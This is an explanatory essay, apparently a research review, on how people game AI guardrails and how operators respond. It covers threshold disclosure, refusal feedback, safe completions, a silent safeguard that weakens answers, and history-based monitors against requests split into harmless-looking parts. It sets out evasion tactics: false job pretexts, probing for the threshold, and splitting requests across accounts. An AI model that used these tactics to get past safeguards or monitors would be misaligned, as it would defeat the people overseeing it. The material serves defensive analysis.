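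Suppose a guardrail's threshold is 0.20 and a user can lower a request's score from 0.25 to 0.15. The user knows both scores and initially considers every threshold equally likely. If the operator publishes examples that score 0.19 and 0.21, the user learns that the threshold lies between them, so the change is certain to work and $\pi$ is 1. If the closest published examples score 0.05 and 0.35, the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The change then raises the chance of an answer from one third to two thirds, so $\pi$ is about 0.33 and a user with $\kappa = 0.4$ won't make the change.

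This protects a bank better than a chatbot, because a refused chatbot user already has an example near the boundary. If the guardrail has refused the request that scores 0.25, the user knows the threshold is between 0.05 and 0.25. The same change now has a 0.5 chance of getting an answer, up from zero, so the user with $\kappa = 0.4$ will make the change. The operator can't withhold this example without hiding the verdict.

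Withholding more examples usually makes users less certain, but it can have the opposite effect. More rules fit the examples that are left, and if most of the additional ones agree with the true rule about a particular change, the user becomes more confident in that change. Yan and Zhang prove that this can't happen under three conditions:

- The rule approves an application when a weighted sum of its features is at least zero.
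- The possible applications cover a sphere evenly.
- Applicants initially consider all such rules equally likely.

Withholding more examples can make applicants more certain if the possible applications don't cover a sphere evenly, or if applicants consider some rules more likely than others. If the rule can use a cutoff other than zero, withholding examples may not reduce their certainty enough. In one such case, certainty falls as the organisation withholds more examples, but $\pi$ stays at one third or more for some change however many it withholds.

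In tests on credit data, users' certainty generally fell as Yan and Zhang removed examples near the boundary. For linear rules, most of the drop came from removing the first few examples. With neural networks, the certainty of the best-placed applicants stayed very high if applicants knew exactly how the bank had trained its network.

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have to be different for them to get the verdict they want. This gives them an example right at the boundary, so Yan and Zhang call such explanations "a non-starter" if the aim is to prevent gaming. They also acknowledge that their own method raises a fairness problem, because it withholds the explanations most relevant to people near the boundary, and in their data this affected some groups more than others.

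### Advice that people will follow

*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) is more positive about counterfactual explanations because it assumes that every change people make in response is an improvement. If a bank tells a customer that she will get a loan once she cuts her credit card debt by 20%, the bank wants her to cut it. The problem is then to choose which advice to give each customer.

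In this model, each rejected person receives one recommendation, and knows neither the bank's rule nor what it recommended to others. People follow a recommendation if the benefit is at least as great as the cost. The bank chooses a set of recommendations that maximises its expected profit. The size of the set is limited because otherwise someone could pose as many different applicants and reconstruct the whole rule. Finding the best set is NP-hard. But if the bank's rule is fixed, repeatedly adding the recommendation that most increases expected profit is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the highest possible expected profit.

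The bank recommends the change that leads to the best outcome among those the person would be willing to make, rather than the easiest one. Suppose any of three changes would get the cleaning question past a guardrail, and a full answer is worth 1 to the user.

| Change | Value the user gives up | Real probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about safe storage | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Ask for less detail | 0.3 | 0.15 |
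| Claim a relevant job | 0.1 | 0.30 |

An operator who followed this method would recommend asking only about safe storage, because the user still gains 0.3 and the answer is the least dangerous. But the method works only if the user doesn't know about the other two options, and a chatbot user can discover them by experimenting or reading about other people's attempts.

Falsely claiming to have a job is gaming. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez leave gaming out of their model because they assume that the link between what the bank observes and how people turn out stays the same after people change. They acknowledge that this may not be true.

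Advice can also harm the people who follow it. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study explanations that simplify a rule. If an explanation exaggerates how much a change will help, people may make an effort that isn't worth it. For example, a user who believes politeness matters might carefully rewrite a request and be refused again. A recommendation that gives both a change and the resulting verdict can't leave people worse off in this way, because they can compare making the change with not making it before they act.

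Vo and colleagues assume that people either follow the recommendation or do nothing. That is realistic for their main example, car insurance, where experimenting might mean buying a different car, but much less so for a chatbot, where another try may take only a few seconds.

Precise advice therefore helps honest users most, but it also gives dishonest users the most certainty. An operator can reduce this conflict by recommending only changes to the request that limit what the answer contains, such as asking only about safe storage.

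### How people react to different refusals

People strongly dislike plain refusals, so operators have good reason to offer more. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies to potentially problematic requests. Each request was worded neutrally, such as one for classic jokes, and participants were asked to imagine either a harmless or a harmful motive for it. They then saw one of five kinds of reply: a plain refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related information, partial compliance, or a full answer.

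Participants liked full answers best, even when they imagined a harmful motive. Partial compliance came second, and reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a plain refusal. Explanations and offers of related information ranked between partial compliance and a plain refusal. Ratings depended most on how well the reply matched what participants had expected, and hardly at all on the motive.

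Partial compliance in this study meant a cooperative but deliberately vague reply that never stated a refusal. Some users may therefore not notice that anything is missing. That makes the boundary harder to find, but a harmless user who needed the missing part may also not realise that rephrasing would help. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees preferred a blunt refusal for a similar reason.

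Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it below every other kind of refusal. Training may therefore steer chatbots away from the kind of refusal people dislike least.

Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with an AI's replies. Depending on the group, the AI refused none, two or four of them, with or without a short explanation. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

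| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction without explanation | Satisfaction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement for people who saw four refusals could have been due to chance. Satisfaction remained low even for those who saw two. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

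The AI explained these refusals by saying that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted. Neither reason concerns safety, and people may react differently to being told that their request is dangerous. But if the pattern carries over to guardrails, explanations do the least to satisfy people who are refused often, even though those people have the most opportunities to learn from them.

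### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has trained its recent models to give partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company's earlier models learned to either answer fully or refuse, depending on whether the user seemed to mean harm. The paper gives two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered one fully and refused the other, because its wording suggested a harmful purpose. This approach gives users a reason to rephrase a refused request, since a more innocent wording may get a full answer.

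With safe completions, the model judges its own answer instead. It learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. During training, each reply gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

For example, a detailed but dangerous answer might have helpfulness $h = 1$ and safety $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A plain refusal is perfectly safe but hardly helpful, and with $h = 0.1$ its reward is 0.1. A safe general answer with $h = 0.6$ gets 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Multiplying the scores still lets high helpfulness make up for slightly lower safety, since a reply with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$ would get 0.7, more than the safe general answer.

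Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other was trained on safe completions. On requests that could be either harmless or harmful, the safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe replies. On clearly malicious requests, it was about as safe overall, though slightly worse on those about illegal activity, and its safe replies scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison, human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time.

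The failures also became less serious. Among unsafe replies to questions about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on safe completions. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole drop. But if unsafe replies typically contain less dangerous detail, a user who gets past the guardrail gains less.

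Rephrasing should therefore help users less under this approach, because dangerous details are equally dangerous however someone asks for them. It can still help a little. OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse users who clearly state a harmful intention, even if the information they want is general enough to be allowed, so a user who hides that intention could get an answer. Claiming a false purpose might also influence how the model judges its own reply.

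*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the boundary between answering and refusing where it was and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals, so users can still tell clearly whether they were refused.

OpenAI has continued with safe completions, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses their rate as the main measure in its tests on difficult requests. The card reports that Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

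The threshold can now also differ between users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. One user's approved request may therefore reveal little about what another user can get. If repeated attempts count towards an account's risk, a user who keeps testing the threshold could also move it.

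It is unclear which kind of feedback most helps people get past a guardrail. Zheng and colleagues tested different kinds of refusal on people, but the participants rated prewritten replies and couldn't try again. Kaneko and Baldwin varied how much each reply revealed, but their attackers were programs. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, but didn't compare kinds of feedback. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people whose requests were blocked to receive a plain refusal, a score, a reason or a partial answer, and then counted how many got through. Researchers could run such an experiment safely with a guardrail that protects something harmless, such as a secret word.

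## Does keeping the boundary secret help?

In the simplest models, hiding a guardrail's threshold can only turn answers into refusals. Secrecy helps the operator if most of those answers would have been harmful, and hurts if most would have been harmless.

The argument for secrecy is that users can't stop just below a threshold if they don't know where it is. Hardt and colleagues rejected this when they set out their basic game, because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, which scores people's credit in Germany with a secret formula. A data donation project collected samples from the public to try to reconstruct it.

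People who face a secret rule therefore usually know something about it, and they act on what they know.

### How a small error grows

Suppose an operator has chosen a rule that allows for gaming, but keeps it secret. Users have to guess the rule and adapt to their guess. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. Write $f$ for the real rule, $\hat f$ for the users' guess, $h(x)$ for the correct verdict on a request $x$, and $\Delta_f(x)$ for what the user sends in response to $f$. Then

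$$\text{price of opacity} = \Pr\big[f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x)) \neq h(x)\big] - \Pr\big[f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq h(x)\big].$$

This is the operator's error rate when users respond to their guess of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the real one. If it is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

In the earlier worked example, users would lower a score by at most 0.20, so a published threshold of 0.30 let through exactly the requests the operator wanted to answer, those that started below 0.50. Suppose the operator hides the threshold and users guess that it is 0.32. Those who lower their scores stop just under 0.32, so the guardrail refuses all of their requests. If scores are spread evenly, the guess misclassifies only 2% of requests, but the guardrail now wrongly refuses 20%.

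The error grows because people who adapt stop right at the boundary they believe in. If their guess is slightly too lenient, everyone who adapted ends up on the wrong side of the real boundary. A guess that is slightly too strict does much less damage because it deters only the few users who could barely manage to adapt.

The table shows both kinds of error as shares of all requests. It also shows what happens if the operator forgets about gaming and sets the threshold at 0.50.

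| Real threshold | What users believe | Wrong refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 (published) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 (published) | 0% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0% | 18% |

Secrecy helps when the threshold is 0.50, because the users who fall short started between 0.50 and 0.70, and the operator wanted to refuse them anyway. For a guess of 0.52, the price of opacity is −20 percentage points. Secrecy can therefore partly make up for a rule that ignores gaming, but it can badly damage one that already accounts for gaming.

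In every row, hiding the threshold reduces the number of answers. Ghalme and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model, because anyone whose verdict changes under secrecy would have been approved under a published rule. Someone who can't find a passing version worth the effort when they know the rule won't find one by guessing.

Secrecy can correct at most the mistakes that the published rule makes. If it changes more than twice that many verdicts, more than half of the changes must be new mistakes, so the price of opacity (the net increase in mistakes from secrecy) is positive.

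### The loan experiment

Ghalme and colleagues measured the harm from keeping a decision rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online marketplace where people lend money to each other. They simulated a lender that used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, and applicants who could change six features, such as the amount they asked for and how much of their credit card limit they used. Each applicant saw the lender's decisions on a sample of other requests and trained a simple classifier to guess the rule.

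When the samples were small, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples per applicant, far more than a chatbot user would normally see, it still raised the error rate by about 4 points. Many applicants had moved in the right direction but stopped short of the boundary.

With small samples, the lender also rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. About half of all applicants counted as qualified, so these rejections alone would have raised the error rate by far more than 9 points. Secrecy must therefore also have stopped many unqualified applicants, which a guardrail's operator might care about more.

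In another part of the experiment, applicants learned only from their friends on the site and from friends of friends. One applicant would have got the loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the lender had rejected all but one of the people she could learn from, so she changed her application and lost the loan. Similarly, a chatbot user who has heard that chemistry questions get refused could add an elaborate story about a job to an innocent question and make it look suspicious.

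The experiment has limits. "Qualified" meant a good grade from Prosper's own risk model, not a repaid loan, and the simulated applicants followed a formula. But the lopsided effect in the table also appears in a separate simulation with a single score. Users' guesses about the boundary were usually wrong in at most 1% of cases, yet secrecy raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points in roughly half the runs and had no effect in the others.

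According to Ghalme and colleagues, the problem arises because an operator who hides the rule no longer knows how people will respond to it. They prove that an operator who could predict users' guesses about the rule could learn a good one in the usual way. A chatbot's operator may be better able than a bank to predict those guesses, because chatbot logs show how people reword refused requests.

### Revealing part of the rule

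An operator can also reveal part of a rule. A technology company might tell job applicants that its interviews cover lists and binary trees, two ways of organising data, without publishing the questions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models an operator that can make any true statement that narrows down the possible rules. Users start with the same beliefs about which rule is in force and discard the rules that the statement excludes. They then make a change only if the increase in their chance of approval outweighs the effort or expense.

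In the simplest example, two thirds of applicants are qualified and one third are not. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can look qualified at a cost of 0.75. The lender approves everyone who looks qualified, but applicants think two other rules are each just as likely: approving only people who look *unqualified*, and rejecting everybody.

If the lender publishes its rule, the unqualified applicants pay 0.75 to look qualified and get approved, so the lender is right about only two thirds of applicants. If it instead reveals only that it doesn't reject everybody, two equally likely rules remain. Looking qualified then gives an applicant the same 0.5 chance of approval as looking unqualified, so nobody pays to change, and the lender is right about everyone.

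The lender would do just as well by saying nothing, since each rule would then have a one in three chance and changing still wouldn't be worthwhile. Saying nothing works better if people can try again. After the partial disclosure, a rejected unqualified applicant can work out which rule is in force, so paying 0.75 to look qualified becomes worthwhile. If the lender had said nothing, two rules would still be possible after a rejection, and a 0.5 chance of approval isn't worth 0.75.

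In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, partial disclosure works better than either full disclosure or secrecy. In a version restated for a guardrail, one user has a dangerous request that scores 1.0 and another has a harmless one that scores 0.6. Lowering a score by $d$ reduces the user's payoff by $d$, and getting an answer raises it by 1. The real threshold is 0.5, but users believe it is 0.9 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.1, and 0.3 with probability 0.7.

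| What the operator reveals | Dangerous request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Lowered to 0.5, answered | Lowered to 0.5, answered |
| Nothing | Lowered to 0.3, answered | Lowered to 0.3, answered |
| That the threshold isn't 0.3 | Lowered to 0.9, refused | Lowered to 0.5, answered |

When the operator says nothing, both users fear the strict threshold and lower their scores enough to pass it, so the dangerous request gets through. If the operator rules out a threshold of 0.3, a threshold of 0.9 becomes twice as likely as one of 0.5. The user with the dangerous request can then give up 0.1 for a two in three chance of an answer, or 0.5 for a certain one. The gamble is worth 0.57 and the certain answer 0.50, so this user gambles and is refused. The user with the harmless request already scores below 0.9 and needs to give up only 0.1 to be certain of an answer.

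This also works only once, because after the refusal the user with the dangerous request knows the threshold is 0.5, lowers the score by another 0.4, and gets the answer.

An operator could also publish a range. Cohen and colleagues show that if users consider every threshold in a range equally likely, a wide range stops them from adapting, while a narrow one makes them aim for its strictest end. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a range is narrow if it spans less than 0.2. An operator with a threshold of 0.4 could truthfully announce that it lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Users would behave as if it were 0.3, and anyone whose request started at 0.5 or above would give up. If the operator published the exact threshold, everyone whose request started below 0.6 would get an answer. The range stops working once users hear that a request scoring 0.39 got through.

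All of this requires the operator to know what users believe, and Cohen and colleagues assume that all users believe the same thing. Even then, choosing the best statement is NP-hard in general. A fast method exists if users consider a limited number of rules and think them equally likely.

### When users rely on old rules

Operators also change their rules, and users who can't see the new one may go by what they know of the old ones. University applicants do this when they look up previous years' cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an operator who judges one person after another and can change the rule each time. If the operator hides the current rule $h_t$, people respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones:

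$$\tilde h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + \gamma h_{t-2} + \gamma^2 h_{t-3} + \cdots}{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots}.$$

The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how long people remember. When it is close to 0, only the latest rule matters, and when it is close to 1, old rules count almost as much as recent ones.

In some situations, an operator who hides each rule can make $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as one who reveals it. This factor is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In other situations, the operator who hides each rule can make $k_{\text{in}}$ times as many mistakes, where $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of different original inputs that people can turn into the same final input.

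The memory factor arises because people keep adapting to a rule that no longer exists. Suppose a guardrail used to answer chemistry questions that mentioned a textbook. The operator then notices that anyone can mention a textbook, and switches to answering questions about safety. Honest users who don't know about the change keep mentioning textbooks and get refused. The new rule takes seven rounds to outweigh a long history of the old one if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 69 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and honest users can be wrongly refused in each of those rounds.

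The other factor, $k_{\text{in}}$, concerns what the operator can learn from a mistake. Someone who knows the rule and can't pass has no reason to change their input, so the operator sees the original, but someone who is guessing may change it and still fail. If ten different requests could have turned into the one the operator sees, the operator can't tell which of the ten it should have answered. This may be less of a problem for guardrails, because a chatbot's logs often include the version the user tried first. But the logs don't help when the user expected a refusal and changed the request before sending anything.

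These are worst cases. Shao and colleagues assume that an opponent picks who comes next, that the operator doesn't randomise, and that at least one candidate rule would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. They prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situation, but the guarantee for their own method is the product of the two. A very cautious method can also keep mistakes roughly below the number of candidate rules, however long people remember.

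In the textbook example, all the extra mistakes are refusals of honest people. Attackers with an outdated disguise are also refused, but correctly.

### Honest users and attackers

Ahmadi and colleagues explain why an operator who picks rules at random can do better by revealing each one. Only the adversary, who chooses which person comes next, is working against the operator. Hiding the rule until the adversary has chosen keeps the adversary from picking the person the rule handles worst. That person just wants approval, so the operator can then reveal the rule to them.

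Even someone who games the rule is useful to the operator if the gaming is predictable, because the operator can allow for it in advance. In this sense, the interests of the operator and the people subject to the rule partly align.

A chatbot's operator can't separate the parties so neatly, because the attackers are among its users. Anything it publishes to help the person storing bottles will also reach the person who wants to hurt somebody. The operator could tell verified organisations more than it tells the public, but most refused users don't belong to one.

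The price of opacity also weights wrong refusals and harmful answers equally, although the two mistakes matter differently here. Suppose that hiding a threshold causes 20 more wrong refusals and 5 fewer harmful answers in every 1,000 requests. The operator makes 15 more mistakes, so the price of opacity is positive. But if one harmful answer is as bad as ten wrong refusals, the operator should still prefer secrecy.

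Cohen and colleagues analyse wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, in a model with a single scale. Publishing the rule keeps wrong refusals as low as possible. Revealing nothing leads to either the same number of wrong approvals as publishing or fewer. An operator that mainly fears harmful answers therefore has an argument for secrecy, at least if each user tries only once.

Most refused users in Kireyev's chat logs tried only once, at least within the same conversation. The price of opacity describes this group best, especially honest people who reword a borderline question before first sending it, are still narrowly refused, and leave. Cohen and colleagues' results fit someone who plans ahead, such as a developer who reads a company's policy before building an app on its model. Shao and colleagues' results fit regular users who rely on wordings that used to work. The attacker in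 Google's report, who reused one pretext for weeks, would have been in the same position after an update.

None of these models fits an attacker who keeps trying. Secrecy only slows such a person down, because each verdict reveals a little more.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

So far the operator has hidden the guardrail's rule but shown each user its decision. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to hide the decision as well.

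On 9 June, the company released the same model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and the development of frontier AI. For most of these subjects, a flagged request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user could see the switch.

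Requests about frontier AI development were the exception. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) the day after the launch, stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective at this kind of work. The company could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. The targeted work included AI chip design and systems for training large models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

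Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work against those most willing to break them. In a later heading of the same document, Anthropic calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that safety wasn't the only motive. Mowshowitz considers both motives legitimate but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

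Critics objected immediately. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that the restrictions would hinder academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. If Fable 5 did badly on a test of training code, for example, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model or the safeguard was responsible. Others said that silent changes would make it hard to trust anything Anthropic released. Lambert considers a model misaligned by definition if it becomes less intelligent without telling him.

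Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and announced that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. The system card's list of changes for 11 June includes updates to both the safeguards and their description. The classifiers remained, and Anthropic maintains that they shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

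### Whom a silent block misleads

The best argument for a silent block is that it gives attackers no clear signal that they've been blocked. Someone who doesn't notice a refusal has no reason to rephrase the request, split it up or take it to another company. They may also waste days on poor advice, which makes misuse harder.

But people can still learn from the quality of the answers. Suppose 80% of deliberately weakened answers are poor, compared with 20% of ordinary ones, and a developer of a competing model initially thinks the safeguard is equally likely to be on or off. One answer then gives the developer about 0.28 bits of information, whereas a visible switch would give 1 bit. If the answers were independent, three poor ones in a row would make the developer 98% sure that the safeguard was on, so silence would delay the developer by a few requests.

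An honest user is much easier to mislead. Someone with no reason to expect the safeguard might start from Anthropic's estimate of a 0.03% chance that it affects any given request. That chance rises to only about 0.1% after one poor answer and about 2% after three in a row. If the classifier has flagged this user by mistake, they will almost certainly blame the model or themselves.

Users who don't know that a safeguard has made an answer worse lose the options that a visible refusal would have left them. They can't correct a misunderstanding, ask another model or complain to the company, and they may rely on an answer that Anthropic has deliberately made worse. Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard exists, which warns these users, but now anyone who does legitimate work on AI has to wonder whether it caused each poor answer they get, including the great majority that no safeguard has affected.

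A visible switch gives attackers the yes-or-no feedback they need to adapt. It also helps the operator find its mistakes, because users can report them. When Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, a journalist noticed the switch and wrote about it. If the safeguard had been silent, the same mistake would have looked like a slightly dull answer.

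## Can a guardrail recognise a harmful request that has been split up?

A guardrail can recognise a split request if it receives all the parts and has information showing that the answers go to one person. Often it has no information about who will combine the answers. Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help either, because every part can score far below any threshold the operator would choose.

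### Three parts that are harmless alone

Rephrasing a dangerous request doesn't make it less dangerous, so an operator can counter rephrasing with a better harm estimator. That may not work when a request has been split up, because approving each part on its own may be the right decision.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and a user splits a dangerous request into three parts, which score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on their own. The three answers together are enough to cause harm, so the third part scores 0.60 when it comes from someone who already has the first two answers. A stateless monitor, which judges each request alone, would allow all three parts, but a stateful monitor would flag the third because it also considers the earlier requests.

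| Request | Score alone | Score given earlier answers | Stateless monitor | Stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 0.02 | 0.02 | Answers | Answers |
| Second part | 0.03 | 0.03 | Answers | Answers |
| Third part | 0.04 | 0.60 | Answers | Refuses |

The separate scores add up to only 0.09, so their sum wouldn't reveal the problem. The danger here comes from the combination, unlike in the simulation with the exploding machine, where many picks were dangerous together because each one carried its own risk.

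Both scores for the third part can be accurate. Suppose 1,000 people send it. Fifty of them got the first two answers from the chatbot, and 30 of those 50 will do harm. Of the other 950, ten found the first two answers elsewhere and will do harm. That makes 40 in 1,000, or 0.04. A stateless monitor would have to refuse all 1,000 people to stop those 40. The stateful monitor refuses 50 people, which stops 30 of the 40 and turns away 20 harmless users.

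This works only if the monitor keeps a record of the right requests. If it keeps a separate record for each account and the three parts come from three accounts, it produces the same scores as a stateless monitor. A monitor with one record for all accounts will refuse the third part even to a user who never saw the first two answers.

### Harm as information gained

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by what a person has learned after a whole series of answers. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to work out a dangerous fact. A filter that checks each output could in principle stop the security adversary, but the inferential adversary may never need a forbidden output.

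Write $p_0$ for the person's confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question before the conversation, and $p_k$ for their confidence after $k$ answers. The leakage is

$$L = p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{p_0}.$$

The formula multiplies by $p_k$ because the ratio alone doesn't show whether a person ends up with a usable answer. One person's confidence might rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and another's from 0.1 to 0.9. Both have grown ninefold, but only the second person has a usable answer. The leakage is about 0.03 for the first person and 2.85 for the second.

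Suppose a dangerous question has four possible answers and the user starts with a confidence of 0.25 in the right one. Three replies raise this to 0.30, then 0.40, then 0.95. The leakage since the start is 0.08 after the first reply, 0.27 after the second and 1.83 after the third. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would allow the first two replies and withhold the third.

In Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, a program asked a larger model a series of about six questions while a safety filter checked the model's inputs and outputs. The program became more confident in the correct answers to test questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. On average, the filter raised at most one flag in every three series.

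To limit the total, an operator could limit the expected leakage of each answer to $\varepsilon$. Glukhov and colleagues prove that over $k$ answers

$$\text{total leakage} \leq k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier ones once the dangerous fact is fixed. The sum disappears if the answers are independent in that sense, but a split request can put all of its danger there. For example, suppose the secret is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Either digit alone reveals nothing about the secret, so each answer has a leakage of zero. The two together reveal it completely, for a leakage of 3.3. A limit on each answer therefore guarantees little unless the operator can also limit how the answers fit together.

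Even without that complication, the limit makes the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a guardrail that gives the real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. It sets

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\, 1\right),$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. Suppose an operator accepts a total leakage of 1 over ten answers, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and one answer could leak up to 0.5. Then $t$ is 0.2, and the guardrail withholds four out of five answers. To keep the same total over 100 answers, it would have to withhold 98%. Harmless users lose just as many answers as attackers, so the model is only $t$ times as useful to them.

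Other methods may sacrifice less usefulness, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method sacrifices some when harmless and dangerous users want the same knowledge. For example, someone who wants to know exactly which bottles to keep apart needs the same fact as someone who wants to combine them. The operator also has to choose $k$, which is difficult without knowing how many accounts one person has.

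### What monitors catch when they see the whole history

A monitor that only looks for suspicious patterns offers no such guarantee, but it can avoid affecting most users. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test from 50 questions about biology and 15 about cybersecurity. They kept only questions that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that several strong models without safety training answered the same way. The monitors had to distinguish parts of these questions from parts of related questions that models do not refuse.

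The table shows each monitor's AUC, the chance that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the monitor judges | AUC |
|---|---|
| One message, with a standard safety filter | 0.60 |
| One message, after training the filter on similar parts | 0.76 |
| A user's most suspicious messages, with the trained filter | 0.79 |
| A user's most suspicious messages, with a larger language model | 0.86 |

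The same larger model scored only 0.71 on single messages, so it gained much more from the history than the small filter did. These are older models, and newer ones would probably do better.

A monitor that keeps only a user's latest messages eventually loses the first parts of a split request. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, from histories of up to 400. This worked better, but when only a small share of a user's messages were harmful, catching the same users meant raising many more false alarms.

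More recent tests cover AI agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. These include 582 harmful tasks split into a median of seven requests, 583 harmless counterparts, and versions of the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in. Most of the other transcripts cover a different threat, hidden instructions for the agent in a web page or email.

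A monitor should also flag harm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues count a first flag as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the goal. The table shows results for split tasks when a monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
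| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, for harmful intent | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the history | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes from the history, picked out by a first model | 93% | 50% |

The history clearly helps, but the monitor that is given one message at a time does much better here than in the 2025 benchmark. This is probably because an agent eventually has to do something openly harmful, such as sending off stolen passwords, whereas a set of answers may never contain such a step.

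Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work. An early flag may prevent harm, but it also interrupts the task before anything has clearly gone wrong. Even the 50% figure is optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. With thresholds chosen on separate transcripts, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

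The monitors also wrongly flagged some transcripts in which the agent refused instead of taking what would have been its first harmful action. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. If a guardrail counted such flags against an account, a refusal could make the user's next request look more suspicious even though the agent had done nothing harmful.

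A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic refusals. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 96% of the harmful ones will wrongly flag about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one it catches. Such a monitor would be more useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. Because a single model wrote all the transcripts, the results don't show how well the monitors would work against people trying to evade them.

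### Looking for patterns across accounts

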